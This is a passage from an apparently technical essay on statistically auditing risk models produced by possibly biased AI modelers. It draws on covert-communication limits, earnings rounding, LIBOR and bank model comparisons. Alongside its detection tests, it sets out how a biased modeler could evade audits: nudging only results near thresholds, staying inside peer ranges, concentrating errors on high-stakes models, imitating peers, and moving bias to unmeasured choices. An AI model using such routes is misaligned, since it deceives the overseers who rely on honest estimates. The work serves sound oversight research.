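Unlike the warden in Bash and colleagues' work, the auditor knows the direction of the shift and can test for it with a plain average. The transmitter there uses a secret code, so to the warden the signal looks like extra noise that averages zero. The warden has to measure the signal's power, which is the average of its squares and must fall as 1/√n. If the auditor didn't know which sign made a system look safer and had to square the deviations, the smallest bias detectable with 80 percent statistical power in 400 models would be about 0.43 instead of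 0.124. It is therefore well worth settling the sign for every model before anyone sees the results.

The version of the law that Bash and colleagues prove assumes that the noise is Gaussian, independent from one use of the channel to the next, and constant in strength. It also assumes that the transmitter and receiver share a long enough secret, and that the transmitter knows a lower bound on the warden's noise (without one, it has to send slightly less). A modeler evading an audit needs no shared secret, because a biased model has its effect without anyone decoding it. The assumptions about noise do matter, because the noise in an audit is honest disagreement among modelers.

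The bell shape is probably the least worrying of these. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) studies the law for general kinds of independent noise, and Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, prove it for channels with a finite set of symbols. Their proof requires that the transmitter can't reproduce the pattern of an idle channel by mixing other symbols. An audit could violate the equivalent condition if the auditor recorded only coarse results, such as whether each one fell inside an accepted range. A biased modeler could then produce exactly the same record as an honest one, and auditing more models would not reveal the bias. Averaging the exact deviations avoids this problem.

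A similar law holds for steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images or other files. According to *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a cover four times as large can hold only twice as much hidden content at the same probability of detection. *Steganographer Identification* (2019) describes the closest parallel to the audit, in which someone spreads hidden data over many images and an analyst pools weak evidence from all of them. But the law has exceptions. In some models of steganography, the hidden content can grow in proportion to n, according to *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013), and *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) describes a similar exception for messages hidden in the timing of a queue. Audits have a different exception, which comes from errors in the reference estimates.

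### When a small bias matters

A bias of 0.05 might seem too small to worry about. Whether it is depends on what happens to the results.

Suppose each result leads to a decision, such as approving a system if its estimated failure probability is low enough. A small bias changes the decision only if the honest result would have just missed the threshold. If every threshold is at the honest mean, where results are densest, a bias of 0.05 flips about 2 percent of decisions, or 8 in 400. If every threshold is one spread above the mean, so that most systems are rejected, it flips about 5 in 400. At two spreads it flips about 1, and at three almost none.

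The same arithmetic converts the totals in the table into numbers of flipped decisions. With thresholds at the honest mean, each spread of total bias flips about 0.4 decisions. A bias that the test detects with 80 percent power would flip about 20 decisions in one year of models, or about 63 in ten years. Whether 63 wrong approvals in 4,000 are tolerable depends on the stakes. Bias confined to the few models where a mistake does the most harm is a separate problem.

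Thresholds don't matter when the consequences depend on the size of the estimate. If a bank holds capital in proportion to estimated risk, estimates that are 5 percent too low reduce the capital held against every loan, and the reductions add up.

A modeler could also flip the same 8 decisions without biasing the other 392 models. When every threshold is at the honest mean, about 8 of 400 results fall less than 0.05 spreads short of it. Moving only those would raise the average deviation by at most 0.001, which the pooled test has no realistic chance of detecting. But the auditor would then find no results just short of the thresholds and about 16 just past them, instead of the usual 8 or so on each side. An honest modeler would have no results just short of the thresholds only about once in 3,000 years. So an auditor who knows the thresholds should also check how the results are distributed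 around them.

### The missing fours in company earnings

Researchers found such a gap in company accounts. American companies report quarterly earnings per share in whole cents, so 13.4 cents becomes 13 and 13.5 becomes 14. A manager who can raise 13.4 by a tenth of a cent raises the reported figure by a full cent. If nobody did this, the first digit after the decimal point in the unrounded figure would be a four in about 10 percent of reports.

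Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022), in *Quadrophobia*, found that when earnings per share are calculated to a tenth of a cent, the last digit is a four less often than the 10 percent expected by chance. Validea's *Look For The Number 4 in Quarterly Earnings* gives the share as 8.7 percent across more than 15,000 companies, and Bloomberg Opinion's *Better to Round Up Than Down* (2018) quotes 7.9 percent, from an earlier draft, for companies that analysts follow. According to figures from the same draft, an adjustment of $44,000 could move the median company's 2013 earnings by a tenth of a cent per share. Many such adjustments may be legal, since accounting rules leave some discretion over which quarter an expense belongs to.

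No one could detect this shortfall in a single company. Ten years of quarterly reports should contain four fours, and at a rate of 8.7 percent they would contain about three and a half. A test on one company would need almost 800 years of reports to detect the shortfall with 80 percent power. But in a sample as large as the one in the study's online appendix, which has up to 681,730 company-quarters of positive earnings, a shortfall of 1.3 percentage points is more than 30 standard errors.

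Losses are a useful check on the explanation. A loss of 13.4 cents rounds to 13 and a loss of 13.5 cents rounds to 14, so a four is the favorable digit for losses. The appendix shows that fours are slightly too common among losses, at 10.33 percent, while fives fall to 9.59 percent, the largest drop between any two neighboring digits. An accident of arithmetic or data entry would be unlikely to reverse direction when the incentive does.

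The result for the whole market gives only limited help in identifying which companies round up. Bloomberg Opinion reports that companies with no fours over ten years had a 6.3 percent chance of reporting one in a later quarter, compared with 8.3 percent for the others. Malenko and colleagues also found that a history of missing fours predicts restated accounts, enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits. *Quadrophobia*, an earlier version of the paper (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009), points out that this holds even if the rounding itself follows proper accounting practice.

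Single cases need more caution. The consultancy AlixPartners recounts that Dell reported no fours from its stock-market listing in 1988 until 2006, and later restated several years of results. An honest company would have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of going 70 quarters without a four. Even so, someone who searched thousands of companies with equally long records would expect to find a few honest ones with no fours.

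In September 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced the first cases from an initiative that uses data analysis to find manipulated earnings per share. It did not say whether the analysis included a check for missing digits. One company made unsupported adjustments, often when its own forecasts showed that it would miss analysts' estimates. Another reversed an allowance late, which added one cent per share in a quarter when it would otherwise have fallen short. Both sets of charges were based on specific accounting entries, which investigators examined after using data analysis to identify the companies. An auditor of risk models would use deep reviews in much the same way.

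The earnings study's benchmark of 10 percent comes from arithmetic rather than another person's estimate, an advantage that an audit of risk models mostly lacks.

### Errors in the reference estimates

If all the reference estimates share an error, pooling makes that error easier to detect, just as it does a real bias. Suppose whoever produced the estimates is habitually cautious by 0.05 spreads. An honest modeler's deviations then average 0.05, and the test flags the modeler 26 percent of the time after one year and about 94 percent after ten. The auditor can't distinguish this modeler from one who has a real bias of 0.05 and is compared with exact references.

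An auditor who knows only that the shared error is at most 0.1 must flag only averages above 0.1 + 1.645/√N. Even if the references are exact, the bias that the test detects with 80 percent power is then 0.224 in one year of models and 0.139 in ten. With more models it approaches 0.1 but never falls below it. If the references err in the direction that hides the bias, that limit is 0.2. The square-root law also no longer holds, because a bias of up to 0.1 in every model can go undetected indefinitely, and its total grows in proportion to N. At the level that the test detects with 80 percent power, the ten-year total is about 560 spreads instead of 157.

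After a few years, better references help more than additional models. Averaging the results of several independent modelers reduces their individual errors but not an error they share. This is a concern when the references come from AI analysts, whose choices may be less varied than those of human modelers. Comparing the references with what later happened would reveal a shared error, but for rare failures there may be no outcomes to compare them with.

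The auditor can also compare the modeler with itself. If the modeler gains from a favorable result in only half of its 400 models, the auditor can subtract the average deviation in the other half, which cancels any error common to all the references. The same logic underlies the comparison of German banks whose capital did or did not depend on an estimate, and the reversed pattern for company losses. The difference between two averages of 200 models is noisier, so the bias must reach 0.25 for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. The test also cannot detect a modeler that applies the same bias in both halves.

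### Correlated errors and new versions

The formulas assume that honest errors are independent, which is doubtful when one AI system writes every model. If each pair of deviations has a correlation of ρ, then N models contain only as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, which is too small to notice in any pair, 400 models are equivalent to about 80 independent ones, 4,000 are equivalent to about 98, and the limit is 100. The smallest bias detectable with 80 percent power therefore never falls below about 0.25, twice the table's figure for a single year.

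An auditor who ignores the correlation loses power and also flags too many honest modelers. With ρ = 0.01, a test that assumes independence flags an honest modeler 23 percent of the time instead of 5. In practice, the correlation is probably higher within families of similar models and close to zero between them. If so, the auditor can average the results within each family and treat each average as one observation. With 40 families of ten models and a correlation of 0.3 within each, the auditor can detect a bias of about 0.24. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), an audit of how well AI models understand price charts, similarly tests independent blocks of related questions rather than individual questions. This works only if the blocks are independent. A mistake that the AI system repeats in every family still looks like a bias and does the same harm.

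Pooling ten years of models also assumes that the modeler stays the same, but developers replace AI systems every few months. If a new version arrives each quarter, the auditor gets about 100 models from each one, enough to detect a bias of 0.25 with 80 percent power. The auditor can still pool across versions to test whether all of them were honest. This works well if the bias has a lasting cause, such as how the developer rewards the system, but badly if the bias is new. If nine years of honest models are followed by one year with a bias of 0.2, a test on all ten years flags the bias 35 percent of the time, while a test on the last year alone flags it 99 percent of the time.

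An auditor can run both tests and lose little ability to detect bias. If each test has a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent, the one-year test still detects a bias of 0.2 about 98 percent of the time, and the ten-year test detects a steady bias of 0.05 about 89 percent of the time.

### Looking more than once

An auditor who retests the accumulated models every year risks flagging an honest modeler by chance each time. If each test has a 5 percent significance level, an honest modeler has about a 17 percent probability of being flagged at least once in ten years. If the auditor kept testing forever, every honest modeler would eventually be flagged. The same problem arises if the auditor stops early because the results look conclusive.

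E-values solve this. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines an e-value as the value of a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff from a $1 bet. If the modeler is honest, the bet doesn't make money on average, so a large payoff is evidence of bias. The auditor can bet the whole payoff on the next model, which multiplies the e-values together. If the modeler is honest, an auditor who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who reports bias only after reaching $20 can therefore check the total after every model and stop at any time, with a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent.

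For a suspected bias of δ, a suitable bet multiplies the stake by exp(δx − δ²/2) after a deviation of x. If δ is 0.2, a deviation of +1 raises the stake by about 20 percent and a deviation of −1 lowers it by about 20 percent. If the real bias is 0.2, the stake reaches 20 after about 155 models on average. The fixed test needs the same number of models for 80 percent power, but the auditor has to choose that number in advance. Being able to stop at any time makes detection slightly less likely. Within 400 models, this bet detects a bias of 0.2 about 95 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a single test at the end.

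The bet has to suit the size of the bias. If it is designed for a bias of 0.2 and the real bias is only 0.05, the stake usually shrinks as models accumulate and may never reach 20. The auditor can avoid guessing the size by dividing the initial stake among bets designed for different sizes, because an average of e-values is also an e-value. Dividing the stake delays detection somewhat. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes recent work on combining e-values.

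An auditor may also want to follow several streams of models at once, for example one for each field. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier sequential audits of language models extended to several streams with a Bonferroni correction, which splits the false-positive rate among them. With 20 streams, the e-value of one stream would have to reach 400 instead of 20. If a small bias is spread evenly, no single stream may ever get that far. If the streams are independent, the auditor can multiply their e-values so that weak evidence from all of them accumulates. The audit needs a further adjustment for new versions of the modeler, because bets lost during a long honest period would delay the detection of a later bias. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) applies betting to streams that change partway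 through.

Sequential tests don't make a small bias easier to find. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used one to check whether AI services secretly replace part of their output with that of a different model. The test stopped early when the two models were easy to tell apart. In the hardest case, fewer than 1 percent of 2,000 simulated runs reached a verdict within 200 queries, and the study treats the rest as indeterminate. To detect a bias of 0.05, even a bet designed for exactly that size needs about 2,400 models on average, which would take six years in the running example. Until then, an auditor who has seen no flag can rule out a large bias but not a small one.

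## Comparing a modeler with its peers

The pooled test compares each result with one reference estimate. A peer distribution lets the auditor compare the modeler's result with many other answers to the same question. This helps because modelers disagree more about some questions than others, so a deviation that is alarming on one question may be ordinary on another. For example, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found in *Banking on Disagreement* that banks that share a loan disagree more about the borrower's risk when the loan is larger.

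If the auditor investigates only results outside the peer range, a modeler can avoid investigation by keeping every result inside the range, even if all of them fall on the same side of its middle.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues, who ran the persona experiments described earlier, propose a measure of how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have done. They call it the m-value, short for multiverse value:

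m(t) = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t) }

Here t is the reported result, and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a distribution Π of analyses without major errors. If 4 percent of those analyses give a result as low as the reported one or lower, m is 0.08. The share is doubled to allow for results that are unusual in either direction. An auditor who cares about only one direction can use the share in that tail without doubling it.

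A p-value measures how surprising a result is when the analysis is fixed and the data could have come out differently by chance. An m-value is similar, but it keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis.

If the reported result is a random draw from Π, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the other results. Its m-value is then uniform between 0 and 1, so 5 percent of honest results have an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues prove this for results that vary continuously.

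### Agentic Bootstrap

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they try and discard, so until recently nobody could observe Π directly. Miao and colleagues estimate it with AI agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes several personas for the question. Some hold opposing beliefs and one is neutral.
2. Twenty agents run with each persona, as in the persona experiments, and the system logs every model they fit.
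3. Other agents revise and review every logged model, and the system drops those that fail.
4. The auditor finds the share of the remaining models that are at least as extreme as the reported result, on whichever side that share is smaller, and doubles it.

The peer distribution for the immigration question consists of the 4,392 models mentioned earlier, and the 60 runs used to build it cost about $100. An auditor can reuse one distribution for every report on the same question, but the modeler in the running example answers 400 different questions. At this price, building a distribution for each would cost the auditor about $40,000.

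The number of peer results limits how finely the auditor can measure an m-value. If the smaller tail holds a share p of K independent results, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/K). With 100 results, an m-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.03. Models from the same run resemble each other, so the formula understates the error. Miao and colleagues calculate their uncertainty by resampling whole runs. With only 20 peers per question, an honest modeler would look safer than all of them about one time in 21, or about 19 times among 400 models.

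### Unusual results in human research

Miao and colleagues applied the method to 897 models from the 42 human teams who had worked on the immigration question. Of these models, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05, and 1.8 percent had one below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, 40 percent of the human teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents'. Comparing only significant results is fairer because they tend to be extreme anyway.

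One human analysis reported a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero. That is overwhelming evidence by the usual standard for sampling error, but the analysis had an m-value of 0.03. The middle 95 percent of the agents' estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so for this question the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than sampling did.

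Miao and colleagues consider the excess of extreme results consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also partly reflect real differences between people and AI agents. About 20 percent of the human models used a type of method the agents never tried. If the agents' analyses are less varied than human ones, honest human results will land in the tails more than 5 percent of the time. The 897 human models are also not independent, since each team contributed about 21 on average.

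The m-value is even less conclusive about one report. If 5 percent of reports would fall in the extreme tail by chance and 13.5 percent do, up to 37 percent of those in the tail could be there by chance. An auditor could use a small m-value to choose a model for deep review, but shouldn't treat it as a finding of bias.

### Which analyses count as peers

An m-value depends on the declared distribution Π, which is itself a modeling choice. Miao and colleagues deliberately include agents with opposing beliefs, because these agents explore analyses that a neutral agent might never try. Including them helps map what is possible, but it also makes a biased result look more ordinary.

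To measure the spread of honest results, the auditor should use only neutral peers. Suppose the auditor adds two groups of biased agents, each as large as the neutral group. One group's results average one honest standard deviation too safe, and the other's average one too cautious. A result two standard deviations on the safe side has an m-value of about 0.05 among the neutral agents alone, but 0.12 among all three groups, so the auditor would probably ignore it.

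The auditor must also decide whether to count every logged model or only the ones that agents would report. A rough first attempt that passes review has the same weight in Π as a final model an agent settled on after nine revisions. The modeler under audit submits final models, so the fairest comparison is with the final models of neutral peers.

Miao and colleagues say that anyone who reports an m-value should fix and publish the agents, personas and prompts behind it. Most importantly, an auditor should fix them before seeing the modeler's results. Otherwise the auditor could choose, perhaps without noticing, the peer distribution that makes the modeler look worst.

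### Four hundred ordinary results

If a modeler's estimated failure probability is always at the 30th percentile of the peer distribution, the m-value is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 every time, and no single result looks suspicious.

An honest result is equally likely to fall on either side of the peer median, so the chance that all 400 would fall on the safer side is about 1 in 10^120. The 30th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution is 0.52 standard deviations from the middle, so the pooled test would flag this modeler after ten models.

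A complete absence of flags is also suspicious. About 20 of an honest modeler's 400 results should have an m-value below 0.05, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 800 million. An auditor who only looks for an excess of small m-values would miss a modeler whose m-values stay at 0.6, because that is above the honest average of 0.5. The auditor should compare the whole set of m-values with the uniform distribution. The auditor should also record the direction of each deviation, because results at the 30th and 70th percentiles have the same m-value, so m-values alone can't distinguish a modeler that leans towards safety from one that leans towards caution.

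If a modeler's results scatter as widely as its peers' but around a slightly safer center, the shift in the average is the only trace. The pooled test's one-year limit of 0.124 spreads corresponds to results centered on the peers' 45th percentile. Peer comparison gives the auditor a well-measured center and spread for each question, but otherwise adds nothing to the pooled test here.

These calculations assume that the auditor sees every model or draws the sample. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* that when the audited firm selects the sample, statistical tests can under some conditions fail to detect that it only looks representative.

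### Errors that fall where the stakes are high

A modeler whose results have the same distribution as its peers', including the average, spread and share in each tail, would pass every test so far. It could still do more harm than an honest modeler if its optimistic errors fall mostly on high-stakes models and its cautious errors fall on the rest.

The trace is a correlation between the deviations and the stakes. To test for it, the auditor scores the stake of each model, subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. The auditor then multiplies each deviation by its standardized stake and averages the products over the N models. For deviations that already average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, this average is the correlation r. If the modeler is honest, r averages zero with a standard error of about 1/√N, so the test statistic is

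z = r√N

A correlation of 0.2 across 400 models gives z = 0.2 × √400 = 4. At the threshold used for the pooled test, this joint test of errors and stakes has about 99 percent power.

A correlation of 0.2 has a large effect when few models have high stakes. In the running example, 40 of the 400 models do. If stakes are scored only as high or low, a correlation of 0.2 means that the 40 high-stakes results are on average 0.6 spreads too safe, while the other 360 are on average 0.07 spreads too cautious. If each spread is a factor of three in failure probability, the modeler's estimates for the 40 high-stakes models are too low by almost half. The histogram of all 400 deviations would still look almost exactly like an honest modeler's.

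The joint test can also miss bias. With 400 models, it has 80 percent power to detect a correlation of 0.124, which here corresponds to an average bias of 0.37 spreads in the high-stakes models. That is three times the uniform bias that the pooled test can detect.

An error that all the reference estimates share cancels out of the joint test because it affects high- and low-stakes models equally. The test gives misleading results if the references are more cautious where more is at stake, which may well happen because the people who produce them may take extra care in those cases. If the references for the 40 high-stakes models are too cautious by 0.3 spreads, an honest modeler will appear to favor safety on those models, and the test would flag this modeler 56 percent of the time.

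A milder problem arises when peers disagree more on some questions than on others. Suppose the honest spread is 1.5 in the high-stakes models, just as banks disagree more about large loans. If the auditor assumes a spread of 1 throughout, the test will flag an honest modeler 13 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The auditor can fix this by dividing each deviation by the peer spread for that question. The auditor should also score the stakes without the modeler's help and before seeing any results, since the errors could easily influence a later score.

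### One loan, several banks

Banks provide a real example of both kinds of test. In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and those that use internal risk models must each report to regulators their estimate of the borrower's probability of default. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) uses these reports for 14,870 loan facilities and fifteen banks from 2010 to 2013. It compares each bank's estimate with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter, so differences between borrowers don't affect the comparison.

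A borrower's probability of default shouldn't depend on which bank is lending, but the banks' estimates differed systematically. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above it. Only three of the fifteen banks averaged below the median. An earlier Federal Reserve Board study of nine banks also found large differences, but only a few banks whose estimates were consistently high or consistently low.

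The median is a weak reference here because on average only 2.4 banks reported on each loan. With two banks, the median is the midpoint of their estimates, so each bank deviates from it by only half the difference between them, and a bank that estimates low makes the other look too cautious. An auditor can avoid the halving by leaving each bank out of its own peer group.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default probability were about 0.07 percentage points lower. The median default probability was 0.7 percent and the average was 2.5 percent. Across portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached one percentage point. For a typical loan, this could change the assets counted towards the capital requirement by a third.

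Plosser and Santos then ran what amounts to a joint test. The link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for the largest third of each bank's loans, where a low estimate saves more capital. It was also stronger for the riskiest borrowers, where a bank has to lower its estimate further to save the same amount of capital, and weaker for publicly traded companies, about which outsiders know more. The findings on large loans and publicly traded companies concern what the bank gains or can do without being caught, but a wrong estimate also does the most harm on large loans.

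Plosser and Santos argue that honest optimism doesn't explain why some banks both hold less capital and report lower risk. The pattern also appears within a single bank over time, as its capital ratio rises and falls. Interest rates support their argument without relying on other banks' risk estimates. Banks with less capital charged more interest for a given reported risk, and their reported risk explained less of the variation in what they charged. Their loan officers apparently used information that wasn't in the reports. The interest-rate evidence is weaker than the rest because only eight banks had enough loans to analyze. The main results, including the one on interest rates, remain in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

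Plosser and Santos also warn that formal comparisons can change what banks report. A bank that expects to be compared with others may report what it thinks they will report, instead of what it believes about the borrower. Keynes described a similar incentive in a newspaper contest where readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

### Quotes near the cut-off

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a set of benchmark interest rates that depended on this kind of comparison. Each day, a panel of large banks (16 for the main dollar rates) reported the interest rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest of the 16 dollar quotes and averaged the remaining eight, so that no single extreme quote could distort the result. By 2007, more than $300 trillion of financial contracts referred to LIBOR, and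 a bank with a large position in such contracts could gain from a small change in the rate.

Snider and Youle (2010) looked for signs of this incentive in *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?*, before regulators' investigations produced any admissions. A later version of the study appears in Youle's *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (2014). In their model, a bank gains from moving the average but risks detection as its quote moves away from its true borrowing cost. Moving the quote past a cut-off adds risk without moving the average any further. If banks are trying to move the rate, their quotes should therefore cluster around the fourth-lowest or fourth-highest quote, whereas a bank that only wanted to look creditworthy would have no particular reason to stop there.

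Some crowding would occur anyway, because similar banks have similar costs. To estimate how much, Snider and Youle fitted a statistical model that predicts each bank's quote from the recent quotes of the whole panel. The model allows two banks to have similar costs for years, but it doesn't allow a bank's costs to follow those of whichever bank is fourth that day. The real quotes jumped more sharply at the cut-offs than the predicted ones. Around the fourth-lowest quote, the difference was significant at the 1 percent level in almost every period between 2005 and early 2011.

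They also simulated the test to see what it could detect. When manipulation was frequent and strong enough to lower the rate by 0.83 basis points on average (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), the test detected a manipulating bank in 97 to 100 percent of samples. When manipulation lowered the rate by only 0.22 basis points, the test detected it in 50 to 60 percent of samples of 150 or 250 days. The gap between the two cut-offs averaged 7.9 basis points, so a bank's quotes could stay well within the range of its peers' quotes and still form a detectable pattern.

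The test is less reliable at identifying the bank responsible. When two quotes are tied at the cut-off, one bank may have moved its quote to match an honest one, and an auditor can't tell which bank did so from the numbers alone. Investigators used documents to establish Barclays' responsibility. The bank paid over $400 million in 2012 and agreed to publish the investigation's findings. The UK regulator examined about 100 requests from traders for a favorable quote, and the bank's submission was consistent with the request in about 70 percent of cases.

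An auditor who investigates results beyond a fixed percentile can run a similar check. If the auditor investigates results in the safest 5 percent of the peer distribution, about 20 of an honest modeler's 400 results should fall in the next 5 percent. A count of 34 would be more than three standard errors above that, even though none of the 34 would trigger an investigation.

### What full imitation leaves

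A modeler could avoid both the pooled test and the joint test by also matching the way its peers' errors and stakes occur together.

The expected harm from a set of models depends on how often a wrong result leads to a wrong decision and on how much is at stake when it does. Both follow from the joint distribution of errors, stakes and decision thresholds, so if this distribution is the same for the modeler as for its peers, the expected harm is too. A modeler that fully imitates its peers therefore gives up all the extra bias it might have introduced, and an auditor doesn't need to care whether it is honest or only imitating honesty.

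This argument has two gaps. The auditor's measure of stakes may omit a kind of harm, in which case the modeler can match its peers on the measure and still differ in the harm it does. More seriously, the modeler can be as biased as its peers.

### Bias that all peers share

A bias that all peers share has the same effect as a shared error in the reference estimates. If the peers' results and the modeler's are all 0.3 spreads too safe on average, the pooled test flags the modeler no more often than it would an honest one. A modeler without this bias would look 0.3 spreads too cautious, with an average z of −6 over 400 models. If its developer corrects this apparent fault, the audit will have introduced the bias into a modeler that didn't have it.

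Something like this happened on the LIBOR panel during the financial crisis. In November 2007, the Barclays staff who submitted the bank's quotes thought the right figure for one of the dollar rates was 5.50 percent. Submitting that figure would have put Barclays 20 basis points above the other banks and drawn unwelcome attention, so they submitted 5.30, the same as another bank. A Barclays manager complained to the association that ran LIBOR that all the panel banks, including his own, were submitting rates that were too low.

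A comparison with an outside rate suggested this, though no comparison within the panel could have shown it. Before August 2007, the banks' quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above the rate that dealers bid for dollar deposits outside the United States. LIBOR then fell below that rate and stayed 10 to 40 basis points below it until late summer 2011. Youle warns that this gap doesn't prove manipulation by itself, because lending between banks had partly stopped and many normal relationships between rates had broken down. In another comparison he cites, with Federal Reserve data, LIBOR was clearly too low only after the failures of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

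European bank supervisors face the same difficulty in interpreting agreement. The European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a yearly comparison of banks' internal risk models. One of its purposes, according to EBA (2025), is to tell banks how their risk estimates compare with those of other banks. This feedback helps a bank find its mistakes and also shows it where the middle of the peer distribution is.

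The latest results, in EBA (2026), show fairly close agreement between banks. The exercise on internal models for trading risk covered 43 banks in 13 countries, and supervisors considered most deviations justified. Value at risk varied between banks about as little as it ever has, while estimates for stressed markets and for defaults among traded assets varied more. For loans, estimated default probabilities became less variable in several asset classes between 2015 and 2024.

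This convergence could come from better data and clearer rules, or from banks adjusting their estimates to match their peers', and the spread of the estimates can't distinguish the two. Comparing the estimates with outcomes is more informative. The EBA's report on credit risk (2026) also does this, and finds that differences in long-run default rates explain some, but not all, of the variation between banks. Loans default often enough for this check to work, but most of the failures that a safety model describes are too rare.

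AI peers are especially likely to share a bias if they run on the same underlying language model, because they learned the same habits in training. A modeler that runs on that language model has those habits too.

Using peers with different base models helps. If two base models each answer all 400 questions once, the difference between their average results has a standard error of about 0.07 spreads, so the auditor can detect a difference of 0.2 spreads with 80 percent power. Such a difference would show that at least one of them is biased, but not which one.

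Agreement between base models is harder to interpret. Miao and colleagues rebuilt their peer distribution with a different company's model and recalculated the m-values of the human results. The two sets of m-values had a rank correlation of 0.93 and agreed in 93 percent of cases on whether the m-value was below 0.05. Miao and colleagues conclude that an m-value reflects the question and the data more than the agent that mapped the analyses. But if few results are below 0.05, the two sets will agree on most cases simply because most m-values are above it in both. If the 93 percent refers to all 897 human results, the two sets disagreed on about 63, while the original distribution put only 121 below 0.05. The agreement could also come from the shared procedure or from habits the two models have in common, so it doesn't show that either model is right.

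An auditor can look for a bias common to all AI peers by comparing them with people. If human experts do the 20 deep reviews without AI help, the auditor can subtract the average AI result from each human result. With a human spread of 1, the average of the 20 differences has a standard error of 0.22. The auditor could then detect a shared bias as small as about 0.56 spreads with 80 percent power, which is more than four times the smallest bias that the pooled test can detect in one modeler.

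## Choosing which modeling choices to measure

The tests so far compare final results, and a small bias in a final result is hard to detect because every honest choice in the model adds noise to it. An auditor who has the model's code can also test one choice at a time by replacing the modeler's option with the one that neutral modelers usually pick, rerunning the model and recording how far the result moves. A choice tested this way is a benchmarked dimension.

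Testing individual choices can be much more sensitive than comparing final results. Suppose the 20 choices on the auditor's list contribute equally and independently to the honest spread. The effect of each choice then has a standard deviation of √(1/20), or about 0.22 spreads. If a modeler has a bias of 0.2 spreads that comes entirely from its choice of distribution, a test of that choice needs only 8 models to detect the bias with 80 percent power, while the pooled test on final results needs about 155.

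But a test of one choice can't detect a bias in any of the other 19. To benchmark a choice, an auditor has to find out what neutral modelers do, so it may only be able to benchmark a few. A modeler that knows which choices are benchmarked can keep those free of bias.

### Work that nobody measures

Economists have studied this problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests don't measure.

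In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate α for measured performance. The best rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how strongly effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises with effort on that same task. The denominator lowers the rate when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measurement is noisy (σ²).

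The numerator accounts for the unmeasured effort that the employer also values. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of it. If the tasks compete one for one and are equally valuable, the best rate is zero, even with perfect measurement. If they don't compete at all, C₁₂ is zero and rewarding one has no effect on the other.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage is best for a builder when the homeowner can measure punctuality but not care, and the job is worthless without care. Any reward for punctuality would draw all of the builder's attention to it. The result doesn't justify measuring nothing in an audit, because the proof assumes that the builder will willingly do some careful work for a fixed wage. An honest modeler may be like that, but a biased one has its own reason to favor a conclusion, and would be free to do so if nobody measured anything.

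A modeler that treats its choices as substitutes can respond to an audit by moving bias from the measured choices to the unmeasured ones. Suppose a modeler has a total bias of 0.2 spread evenly over the 20 choices, and the auditor benchmarks five of them. If the modeler wants a particular total, for instance to get an estimate below an approval threshold, it can move the bias from those five to the other 15 and keep the total at 0.2. If the bias comes from a separate habit in each choice, the bias in the other 15 stays the same and the total falls to 0.15.

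Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other responses that an auditor could adapt. An employer can encourage one task by restricting the activities that compete with it. Similarly, an auditor could fix a modeling choice by rule, so that the modeler can't bias it. An employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An auditor could likewise ask a second modeler to make the choices that are hardest to benchmark, though this only helps if the second modeler doesn't share the first one's bias.

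### When the auditor expects a response

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an auditor who takes the developer's response into account. The auditor receives a statistic for each kind of harm, such as the rate of false alarms for one group of people. Each statistic includes deliberate noise to protect the people in the data, a technique called differential privacy. A fixed privacy budget limits the total precision, so making one statistic more precise leaves less precision for the others. The auditor also has limited capacity to follow up on the results.

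The game has three steps:

1. The auditor commits to a share of follow-up capacity πⱼ and a share of the privacy budget εⱼ for each statistic j. Together these give an observability score ηⱼ = πⱼαⱼ(εⱼ), where αⱼ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how informative the noisy statistic is.
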